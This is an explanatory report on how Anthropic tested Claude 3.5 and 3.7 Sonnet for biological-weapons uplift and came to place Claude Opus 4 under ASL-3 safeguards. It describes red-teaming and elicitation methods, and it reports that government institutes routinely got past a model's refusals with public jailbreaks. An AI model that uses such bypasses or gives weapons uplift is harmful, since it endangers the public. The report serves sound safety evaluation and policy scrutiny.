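# Anthropic's path from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the ASL-3 designation of Claude Opus 4

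## What are ASL-3 and the CBRN-3 threshold?

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Since September 2023 it has had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that ties the safeguards a model must have to its dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with biological and similar weapons. On 24 February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, and warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need a stricter set, called ASL-3. Less than three months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on testing that accompanied the release, describes this step as "precautionary" and "provisional". Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 was capable enough to need ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out.

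The models in this history are:

- June 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under ASL-2.
- October 2024: an upgrade that kept the same name, which Anthropic's later documents call Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), also under ASL-2.
- 24 February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under ASL-2, with the warning about its successor.
- 22 May 2025: Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

### The policy and its two standards

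In 2023, Anthropic described the RSP as having an if-then structure: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. The numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely follow the biosafety levels for laboratories handling biological materials. Anthropic conceded in the first version of the policy that the analogy is imperfect. The highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, but the higher ASLs cover systems that nobody has built, so the company has to act on parts of the policy before it can specify the rest.

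Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024 and applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It sets Capability Thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance, and the Required Safeguards that apply if a model reaches them. An ASL Standard is a package of these safeguards in two parts. The Deployment Standard guards against misuse by people with access to the model, and the Security Standard guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's protections.

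The ASL-2 Standard is meant to make misuse less common and to stop most opportunistic thieves from obtaining the model weights. Under the stricter ASL-3 Standard, Anthropic must show that its defences hold up against persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability, and that most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, would have great difficulty stealing the weights. The standard does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic. The policy specifies these outcomes and leaves the choice of controls largely to the company.

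The term "ASL-3 model" can be misleading because the meaning of "ASL" has changed. In the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it referred to both models and safeguards, but since version 2.0 it has referred only to safeguards. Opus 4 is called an ASL-3 model because it runs under ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not it has crossed a capability threshold.

### What the CBRN-3 threshold covers

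CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) "in obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1 of 31 March 2025, gives this definition in an appendix. Version 2.1 introduced the label "CBRN-3", though version 2.0 already contained the definition.

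The summary table near the front of both versions instead says that the model helps such people "create/obtain and deploy" the weapons. The difference between "or" and "and" could matter, because significant help with production alone would be enough under the appendix's wording, while the table's wording suggests that the help must extend to use. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's account of the safeguards it introduced with Opus 4, also contains both wordings. In practice, Anthropic's testers look at separate bottlenecks and also try to estimate success over the whole path.

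Neither wording specifies how much help counts as "significant". Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, treats the list as sensitive, and plans to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Outside readers therefore know roughly where the threshold is but cannot check a test result against it.

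For the threshold, Anthropic compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The fixed 2023 baseline means that improvements accumulate from one model to the next. If Anthropic instead compared each model with the newest tools on the market, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model looking much more dangerous than its rivals. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and says that the date is meant to clarify what the threshold means.

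A model that crosses the CBRN-3 threshold requires both parts of the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic reasons that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and it sees no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but nearly all of Anthropic's own testing is for biological ones. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* explains that the company concentrates on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes. For radiological and nuclear risks, it relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy and a formal partner since February 2024. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.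 The published evidence about the threshold is therefore almost entirely about biology.

### How to measure a capability that nobody can test directly

A company cannot lawfully or safely test whether its model helps a novice build a biological weapon by letting a novice try, so it has to use proxy tasks, which are safe or partial tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these included written plans, multi-step virology tasks that the model carried out with software tools, and sets of questions on laboratory skills and on weapons. Outside experts also spent days in conversation with the model to see how much dangerous help they could get, a method known as red-teaming. The testing focused much more on long processes with many steps and several points of failure than on whether the model would reveal a single fact.

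Some of these tasks measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. If a control group scores 20 points out of 100 on average and a group with the model scores 50, the uplift ratio is 2.5.

Testers also have to choose which version of the model to test. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may score badly on a weapons question because it declines to answer, so the score would not measure what it knows. Attackers may get around the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, or may steal the weights and remove that training altogether. Anthropic therefore commits to testing versions without such safety mechanisms, called "helpful-only" models.

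Anthropic also tests snapshots, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. It tested six for Claude 3.7 Sonnet: an early one with minimal finetuning, two helpful-only previews, two release candidates and the final model. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score any snapshot had reached. The public card mostly gives the final model's results, so some published figures may be lower than those used in the decision.

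### Rule-out tests, rule-in tests and the zone between them

Suppose an airline wants to know whether a passenger could land a jet if both pilots fell ill. It can't hand her a real jet, so it starts with a written quiz on the cockpit instruments. If she gets 2 out of 20 answers right, she can't land the plane. If she gets 19 right, she may be a pilot or may only have read the manual, so the quiz works only as a rule-out test.

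The airline then puts her in a simulator and has her land ten times without help. Ten good landings would be evidence that she can do it, which makes the simulator a rule-in test. But if she gets 19 answers right and lands safely six times out of ten, the airline still hasn't shown whether she can land a jet.

Several of Anthropic's tests can give an inconclusive result. For its long virology tasks, Anthropic set a rule-out threshold of 50% and a rule-in threshold of 80%; a score between the two means that further evaluation is needed. For the trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic decided in advance that an average score of 80% among participants with access to the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. An average below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong.

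Under Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift ratio of 5 or more in a "real-world" trial meant significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less meant acceptable risk. Anthropic applied a similar limit to the written plans to be conservative, since a plan on paper leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. But if scores are capped at 100 and the control group averages more than 20, a ratio of 5 is impossible, however good the model is. The ratio in a written trial can be too high to clear a model, but it may be unable to reach 5.

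Rule-out tests also stop being useful once models routinely score high on them, because a high score can't show that a model is below the threshold. Testers call such tests saturated. A company can then lose the ability to rule out a threshold either because the model has become much more dangerous or because the available tests have become too easy to show whether it has, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

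In the middle zone, the RSP places the burden of proof on Anthropic. To stay under ASL-2, the company must make a positive case that the model is "sufficiently below" the threshold. The 2024 version of the policy divides that case into four parts. Anthropic must map the most likely and most serious ways attackers could use the model, and present tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. In the part the policy calls elicitation, it must show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model. It must also forecast how the results may change before the next round of tests.

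If Anthropic cannot make that case, it must "act as though" the model has surpassed the threshold. It must then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4, the next level up. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a substantial period when it cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though models are not demonstrably close to the threshold. The policy therefore provided for a precautionary designation like Opus 4's months before that model was released.

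Anthropic's announcement of the new safeguards supports reading the ASL-3 designation as either a choice or an obligation. The company acknowledged that its policy requires the stricter standard if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, but also wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". These statements are compatible, because Anthropic may choose the stricter standard before its assessment is complete but must apply it once the case for ASL-2 has failed.

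If the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready when a model needs them, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If those measures are inadequate, Anthropic must withdraw the model or, for security shortfalls, delete its weights. It must also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely, because interim protections were available.

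### Who decides

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team runs the capability tests and writes them up in a Capability Report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviews and critiques. The report and the review go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a designated staff member who works to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the company carries out the policy.

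The usual single pass was not enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the first results showed what Anthropic called "complex patterns" in the model's capabilities. The two teams went through several rounds, revising their analyses and challenging each other's assumptions. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. It followed the same process for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and considered the trend across snapshots as well as the scores of the release candidates.

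Outsiders have a limited role in these decisions. If the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide to deploy, they must first share the decision and the underlying reports with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. The policy does not require either body's approval. Roughly once a year, a third party is to review whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its substantive judgements were right. This may matter little in a clear case, but when the ruling depends on how much weight to give conflicting tests, the policy leaves a good deal to the judgement of people who work for Anthropic.

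### What early warning the policy was meant to give

The policy's glossary defines evaluations as tests that give early warning when a model is approaching a Capability Threshold, and states that they should trigger before a model reaches a dangerous capability. How early they trigger depends on the rules about timing.

Under version 2.0, Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. A model qualifies if it has had either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms, or six months' worth of finetuning and better elicitation. Anthropic measures finetuning and elicitation progress in calendar time because it has no better measure. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order full tests at any time. The tests and the decision should ideally take about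 a month from when the model meets either condition.

Anthropic roughly estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from about 2018 to May 2024, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these make nearly twelvefold growth a year, and at that pace a fourfold increase takes between six and seven months. The two conditions would therefore be met at about the same time, roughly twice a year. Releases do not need to follow that schedule, and Opus 4 came out only 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

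The 2023 version was stricter on paper. It called for tests every three months and a "6x buffer" between current models and the threshold. If the buffer was measured on the same scale as the fourfold testing interval, a model that passed one test with slightly more than a sixfold margin could grow fourfold before the next and still be short of the threshold when that test found it inside the buffer. At the growth rate above, a sixfold margin would give almost nine months of warning before a model crossed the threshold. This assumes that dangerous capability rises smoothly with compute, which nobody had established.

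Anthropic dropped both rules in October 2024. It had found that the three-month schedule pushed its teams towards frequent testing at the expense of thorough testing and better methods. It also judged that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say with confidence how large the buffer should be. That is a fair reason to distrust a sixfold buffer, but without one, nothing in the policy guaranteed, even on paper, a warning before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic instead had to judge whether a model was "sufficiently" far from the threshold. If a model was just barely below it, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

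Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that would substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the current one. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, and narrowed the range of insiders against whom the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect. Neither version changed the rules on when to test, what to forecast or how to act when a threshold cannot be ruled out, so the same rules applied from the February warning to the May release. Anthropic (2026) has since issued a third version of the policy.

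With the buffer gone, Anthropic relied mainly on the forecasting rule to look ahead. Each full assessment must include informal forecasts of whether further training and elicitation will improve the results before the next expected round of full tests. A footnote divides this into estimates of how much widely available elicitation techniques may improve and how the model will perform on the same tasks when the next round begins. Anthropic calls both open research questions and hopes to improve the forecasts until "they can be relied upon for risk judgments", so it evidently did not think they could be yet.

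In the rule's footnote, "the model" most naturally means the one being tested, not a successor with a different name and perhaps a different size. The policy's disclosure rules cover summaries of the Capability Reports and plans for future assessments, but they don't mention the forecasts. Under this wording, Anthropic could have released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 without telling the public anything about what it expected of the next model.

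## What warning signs did Claude 3.5 Sonnet give in 2024?

Anthropic had warned about biological misuse before it had its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, described a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing whether Anthropic's model would give out harmful biological information. The experts learned to jailbreak the model and worked through a private interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public products. The company concluded that models "might soon present risks to national security, if unmitigated".

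In most of the areas studied, the model seldom gave detailed, accurate answers at an expert's level, but in some it did so frequently. Larger models were more capable, and Anthropic expected software tools to help them further. It thought a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and do some things the attacker otherwise couldn't. Anthropic judged both effects probably small in 2023 but growing fairly fast, and thought the risks might become real in two to three years rather than five or more.

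That put the danger between July 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 slightly earlier, in May 2025, but the designation was a precaution and does not show that the risk had become real.

Anthropic kept the details secret because they were sensitive, so outsiders had to take the finding largely on trust. It did say that it wanted to repeat, with each new generation of models, an experiment measuring how much faster someone could work towards causing harm with a model than with a search engine. Later uplift trials closely resemble that experiment.

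### The two model card addenda

A model card is a developer's published account of what a model can do and how the developer tested it. Anthropic documented each version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its own addendum to the card for the older Claude 3 family.

The one-page safety section of Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, dated 20 June 2024, describes automated tests of CBRN knowledge and measurements of how much the model improved non-experts' performance on related tasks. Anthropic had set deliberately cautious numerical "thresholds of concern" in advance. A model that passed one might be getting close to ASL-3, and a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, evaluation leaders and outside experts would then decide whether it needed more tests or stronger protection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in risk-relevant areas than Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's previous best model,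 but did not exceed the thresholds, and Anthropic classified it as ASL-2.

The addendum gives neither the model's CBRN scores nor the thresholds, so a reader cannot tell how far short of the thresholds the model fell. It does give the model's score on an internal coding test (64%, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus).

There was also some doubt about the measurements. Anthropic tested a model that had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and used internal research techniques to get answers out of it and estimate how a helpful-only version would have done. Anthropic acknowledged that this could underestimate the capability, because a model with safety training may hedge even when it answers. The UK's AI Safety Institute also tested a near-final version, but the addendum gives none of its results. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post published the same day, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) suspected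 that the institute had only the shallowest kind of access. He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned anything better, and that it had described its techniques for getting past refusals as internal. This is indirect evidence, but if he was right, the institute may have had a harder time than Anthropic finding out what the model could do.

Anthropic's October *Model Card Addendum* covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic again tested CBRN knowledge and help to non-experts, adding manual red-teaming and new baselines for comparison. The upgraded Sonnet improved on both knowledge and skills. Anthropic judged that it had not shown capabilities requiring ASL-3 safeguards in any domain and did not need them "at this time". The addendum again gives no CBRN scores, and it omits the thresholds of concern from June. Part of the improvement may have come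 from Anthropic's better methods for drawing out what a model could do.

The new model could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. Anthropic concluded that this probably did not change the CBRN risk unless the model also did well enough on the knowledge and skills tests. Whether that conclusion was reassuring depended on test results the company had not published.

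Neither version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet went through the full assessment in Anthropic's policy. The June model fell short of the fourfold increase in effective compute that would have required one, and Anthropic stated in October that its new models had not triggered the requirement either. Anthropic tested the October model anyway, but the policy did not oblige it to estimate how close further progress might bring its models to ASL-3. The forecasting rule in version 2.0 of the policy, which had taken effect a week before the October release, applies to full assessments.

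### The government tests before the October release

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), government bodies that test advanced models, also examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). They shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the model's release and published a joint report four weeks after it, on 19 November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). UK AISI withheld its biology findings, so all the public biology results come from US AISI.

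US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. It chose this test because models already scored close to human experts on many textbook-style tests, so further gains there would be uninformative. People with PhD-level expertise had also answered LAB-Bench questions, providing a human baseline. The institute ran five of the eight question sets, totaling 1,166 questions. The human experts could use outside tools on two of these sets, so the institute gave the models a programming environment with biology software.

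| Question set | Questions | Subject | Software tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | DNA and protein sequences | Yes | Slightly better |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Multi-step molecular cloning | Yes | Significantly worse |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Laboratory protocols | No | Significantly worse |
| FigQA | 181 | Figures in research papers | No | Significantly worse |
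| TableQA | 244 | Tables in research papers | No | Similar |

On the sequence questions, the model did significantly worse than the experts without tools, but with tools it overtook both the experts and the institute's reference models (the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview). The tools had no clear effect on cloning. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes' summary on the website of NIST, the agency that housed US AISI, describes the model's performance without tools as comparable to that of the reference models and well below the experts in most cases.

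*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a response from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, treats the findings on biology and safeguards as alarming. The biology results support only a weaker conclusion, because US AISI tested the handling of DNA sequences, an everyday skill in molecular biology that could also help someone working with a dangerous pathogen. It did not test knowledge of biological weapons or help with plainly dangerous work. The institutes also cautioned that their results did not show whether any model was safe to release.

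With tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) already matched the experts on the sequence questions, which limited what the test could show. The institute wrote that multiple-choice questions are particularly useful when they expose large gaps in a model's knowledge. Once a model matches the experts, other evidence is necessary, such as trials in which people carry out laboratory tasks with its help. The institute expected that more specialised tools, web search and access to the scientific literature would raise the scores further.

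The findings on safeguards were less reassuring. US AISI got past the model's built-in refusals in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and UK AISI found that it could routinely do the same. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems, and that a developer may have protections beyond the ones the institutes tested. Even so, the model's refusals alone could not reliably keep a determined user from getting at its biological knowledge.

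### What Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Four months after the October release, Anthropic published the biology comparisons that the addendum had left out. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and the two models scored similarly on several tests.

Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed comparably on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult virology questions from SecureBio, and that both surpassed the human baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result was similar. Both were well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. In a trial that scored people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, and Anthropic again described the two models as comparable.

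Much of the biological capability that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was already present in the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the public had been using since October 2024. Red-teamers from the consultancy Deloitte found that the newer model sometimes gave more accurate and relevant information, and it scored slightly higher on LAB-Bench.

These signs raise the question of whether Anthropic could have given its warning about the next model several months earlier. They do not show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) should have had ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic judged even Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and no participant in the trial produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

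### Did the signal already exist in October 2024?

The capability almost certainly existed in 2024, because Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) by then and later tests could only reveal what the model could already do. It is less clear whether Anthropic knew about it at the time, because the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not date the older model's tests.

The weapons questions are the warning sign that Anthropic is most likely to have known about at the time. Anthropic compared the models with human baselines from the summer of 2024, and the October addendum mentions new baselines without naming the tests, so the company plausibly had these 33 questions, and a score on them, before the release. A score near 17 would have looked like a pass, but it would also have shown that the model could beat experts on about half of the questions.

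The virology result could have come from either period. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, published in March 2025, reported that Claude had gone from below world-class virologists to comfortably above them within a year. The post draws on work across four model releases, so Anthropic may have tested each model as it was released. But it could also have tested the older models later to show the trend.

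The evidence points to a later date for the trial of weapons plans. According to a caption in the same post, Anthropic employees in the trial used either a preview of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the latest production version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A production version is already available to customers, so this part of the trial probably took place after the October release. Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which retells a TIME magazine investigation, gives a timeline that fits: at a conference in February 2025, five members of the Frontier Red Team received results from a controlled trial, and Anthropic then held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. That account is second-hand and concerns the newer model, but if Anthropic ran the two models side by side, it would have learned about both at around the same time.

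The comparison between the two models is also rougher than the word "comparable" might suggest. Anthropic described the experiments as small, and the average scores of people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had margins of about 20 points either way, so the experiments could have missed a real difference between the models. If the production version still refused some requests, the trial may also have underestimated what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do without its safeguards.

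Anthropic had some evidence about uplift before the October release, since both addenda mention tests of how much the model helped non-experts. Without the designs or scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the results of those tests agreed with the later trial. Most likely, Anthropic knew in October that the model was getting better at biology, and said so without numbers, but got its clearest evidence of uplift from a trial it ran afterwards. If so, the company missed a chance to publish partial evidence in 2024, but there is no good evidence that it withheld the later trial result.

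### Forecasts of ASL-3 in late 2024

In a podcast interview in November 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not be surprised if the company reached ASL-3 in 2025. He said there had been some concern that it might happen in 2024, which he thought was still possible, and that he would be very surprised if it took until 2030. He also said that people at the company hotly debated the timing.

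Later in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei told opponents of regulation that the risks were serious. He said Anthropic measured its models every few months and found them getting better at the worrying tasks as well as useful ones. He wanted action in 2025, and said that "the risks aren't here yet, but I think time is running short".

This public forecast gave a better idea of when ASL-3 might arrive than the two addenda did, and Anthropic did apply ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. But Amodei did not say whether he expected a model to cross the threshold or only to be designated ASL-3 as a precaution, and he gave no probability for 2025. He also did not connect the date to any particular result in biology, so listeners could not tell whether he had new evidence or was extending a trend.

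## What did the biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet find?

Dario Amodei gave no test results when he talked about ASL-3 in November 2024. Three months later, Anthropic published some in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which covers six tests of biological risk. People worked with the model in two of the tests. In one, trial participants wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, and in the other, experts questioned the model over several days. In the other four tests, the model worked alone, on a long series of virology tasks and on three sets of questions.

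Anthropic tried to get the highest scores it could, because a low score on a rule-out test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. It used a helpful-only version of the model where it had one, and turned on extended thinking, a new feature that lets the model reason at length before it answers. It also used best-of-N sampling, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the best attempt counts. For most of the automated tests it gave the model software tools, and it rewrote its prompts after studying where the model went wrong.

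Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results because it considers them too sensitive to publish, but it gave the full assessment to its outside red-teamers and to the organizations that tested the model before release.

### The trial of weapons plans

Anthropic ran an experiment in which participants had 12 hours, spread over two days, to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and others came from a company called Sepal AI. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the test group also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. Both groups could use any software they liked but got no advice on how to use it. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

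| Participants | Average without the model | Average with the model | Uplift ratio | Average needed for a ratio of 2.8 | Average needed for a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal AI | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | 2.1 | 67% | 120% |
| Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | 2.1 | 76% | 135% |

The model roughly doubled the scores in both groups. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was a ratio of 2.8, and the participants with the model would have needed another 17 to 19 points on average to reach it. The control groups scored too high for a ratio of 5, which would have indicated significant additional risk, to be possible. The criterion that could actually have counted against the model was an average score of 80%, which Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities, and neither group came close to it.

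On average scores alone, the trial would have been inconclusive. The Sepal participants who used the model averaged exactly 50%, the line below which Anthropic would have suspected errors in several key steps, and the employees who used it averaged somewhat more. The case for ruling out the threshold therefore depends on the ratio, which depends heavily on how well people did without the model. If the Sepal control group had averaged 18% instead of 24%, or the employees' control group 20% instead of 27%, the same test-group scores would have given a ratio of 2.8.

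It is hard to judge how likely such a shift was, because Anthropic does not explain what the figures after the plus-minus signs measure. If they measure the uncertainty of the averages, the true average with the model could have been as high as 71% for the Sepal participants and 77% for the employees, and both ratios would be slightly above 2.8. If they measure how much individual participants differed, the averages are more reliable, by an amount that depends on the size of the groups. Anthropic did not publish the group sizes for this trial, but it used groups of 8 to 10 people in the equivalent trial of Claude Opus 4.

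If the figures do describe individuals, they also show that the model helped some people much more than others, since scores varied more than twice as widely with the model as without it. One Anthropic employee scored 91%, 34 points above the average for employees who had the model. Because the threat could come from a single capable attacker, the best plans may matter more than the average one.

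Every plan in the trial, including the one that scored 91%, contained critical failures and would not have worked. The rubric evidently gave partial credit, but one mistake can ruin a real attempt. Neither the participants with the model nor those without it produced a workable plan, so by that measure the model gave no advantage.

This is probably the most reassuring result of the trial, but small groups can easily miss a rare success. If one person in ten could write a workable plan with the model's help, about a third of groups of ten would contain nobody who managed it.

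Anthropic treated its limit of 2.8 as conservative because a plan is easier to write than to carry out, but it said it was not sure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world. Its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which it did not publish. It was also unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed thought that tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the laboratory bench and not from reading, was important, while some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. If the sceptics are right, a good written plan is more useful to an attacker than Anthropic assumed. After the release of Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considered whether company tests of this sort capture the real danger.

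### The long virology tasks

The virology tasks tested the model without a human participant. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test whether the model could complete a process resembling the acquisition of a dangerous virus. The process has 13 subtasks, some on workflow design and others on laboratory protocols. The model had to complete all 13 accurately to succeed.

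Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% under what Anthropic calls the most conservative approach to scoring. That is between the 50% threshold for ruling the risk out and the 80% threshold for ruling it in, so Anthropic considered the result inconclusive.

The model's 69.7% score is different from its chance of completing the whole process, which could be much lower. Anthropic doesn't explain how it turned the 13 subtasks into a percentage. But if a model had a 70% chance of getting each of 13 steps right, and the steps did not affect one another, it would get all of them right about once in a hundred attempts. At 80% per step, it would succeed about once in eighteen attempts. A real attacker could do better by repeating a failed step or getting help elsewhere, or worse by not noticing that a step had failed.

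This is the only one of the six tests for which Anthropic reported no comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). That is unfortunate, because on this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to a threshold that would have counted as positive evidence of ASL-3 capabilities. The score was high, but readers cannot tell how much it had risen since October 2024.

Anthropic did not describe a follow-up test to resolve this middle-zone score, so the extra evidence presumably had to come from the other five tests.

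### The three sets of questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) combines images with written statements, and the model must identify which statements are true. Anthropic used the hardest version, which gives credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. On a question with five statements, a random guess would be right about once in 32 tries. Experts who took the test averaged 22.1%, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. The test was not yet public in February 2025, but the major AI companies shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

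Anthropic and Deloitte had human experts answer some of the questions and found that the experts did well only within their own narrow specialities. Anthropic therefore set the threshold at consistent expert-level performance in every branch of virology on the test, which would require broader knowledge than any individual expert has.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the human baseline, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) had. The published comparison is with the baseline as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the model was at expert level in every branch. This made little practical difference, because the test can't show that a model lacks the experts' knowledge if the model outscores them overall. Anthropic later described the test as saturated for this reason, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

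The bioweapons knowledge questions are closer to the danger the threshold describes. Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity wrote the 33 questions, which concern particular steps in making a biological weapon. In the summer of 2024, three groups answered them: novices with science or engineering degrees, people with a degree in a relevant field, and experts with a relevant doctorate. External experts then marked the model's answers by hand and compared them with the human ones.

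In this test, the model stands in for a novice who has its help. Anthropic would consider the threshold reached if the model matched or exceeded the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the experts on 17. The threshold counts ties but the reported score may not, so ties could narrow the gap of ten questions. Anthropic does not say how many ties there were.

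Anthropic warned that the results also vary because people grade the answers. It later gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 18, a difference of one question, which still leaves the model well short of 27.

The threshold of 27 is less obviously right. A novice who can answer half of these questions better than someone with a doctorate has gained a great deal. The high threshold makes sense if an attacker must get nearly every step right, because a plan with expert advice on only half the steps would still fail. That fits Anthropic's view that the process contains several bottlenecks. But an attacker might be able to fill some of the remaining gaps from other sources, and we can't tell which ones from a count of questions.

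The graders noticed that extended thinking often did not seem to improve the answers, which were similar in quality to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). This is plausible, since longer reasoning does not help much when the model never learned the relevant fact. So the main new feature of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make it noticeably more dangerous on the test most directly about weapons.

The last set of questions came from LAB-Bench, the public test of practical biology that the US AI Safety Institute had used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) a few months earlier. Anthropic chose four parts: interpreting figures, finding errors in laboratory protocols, working with DNA and protein sequences, and planning molecular cloning. A model would reach the threshold if it performed at or above human level on all four.

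Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher than its predecessor on each part. In a post the following month, Anthropic reported that the model was better than human experts at cloning and was approaching their level on protocols and sequences, but was still worse at reading scientific figures.

So the model had not met the threshold as Anthropic had written it. Anthropic could have declared on that basis that the test still ruled out ASL-3, but it instead declared the test saturated and stopped treating it as a valid rule-out. That was the more cautious choice, and there were good reasons for it, though Anthropic did not spell them out. The model's difficulty in reading a chart is unlikely to stop a determined attacker, who can read the chart himself or describe it to the model in words.

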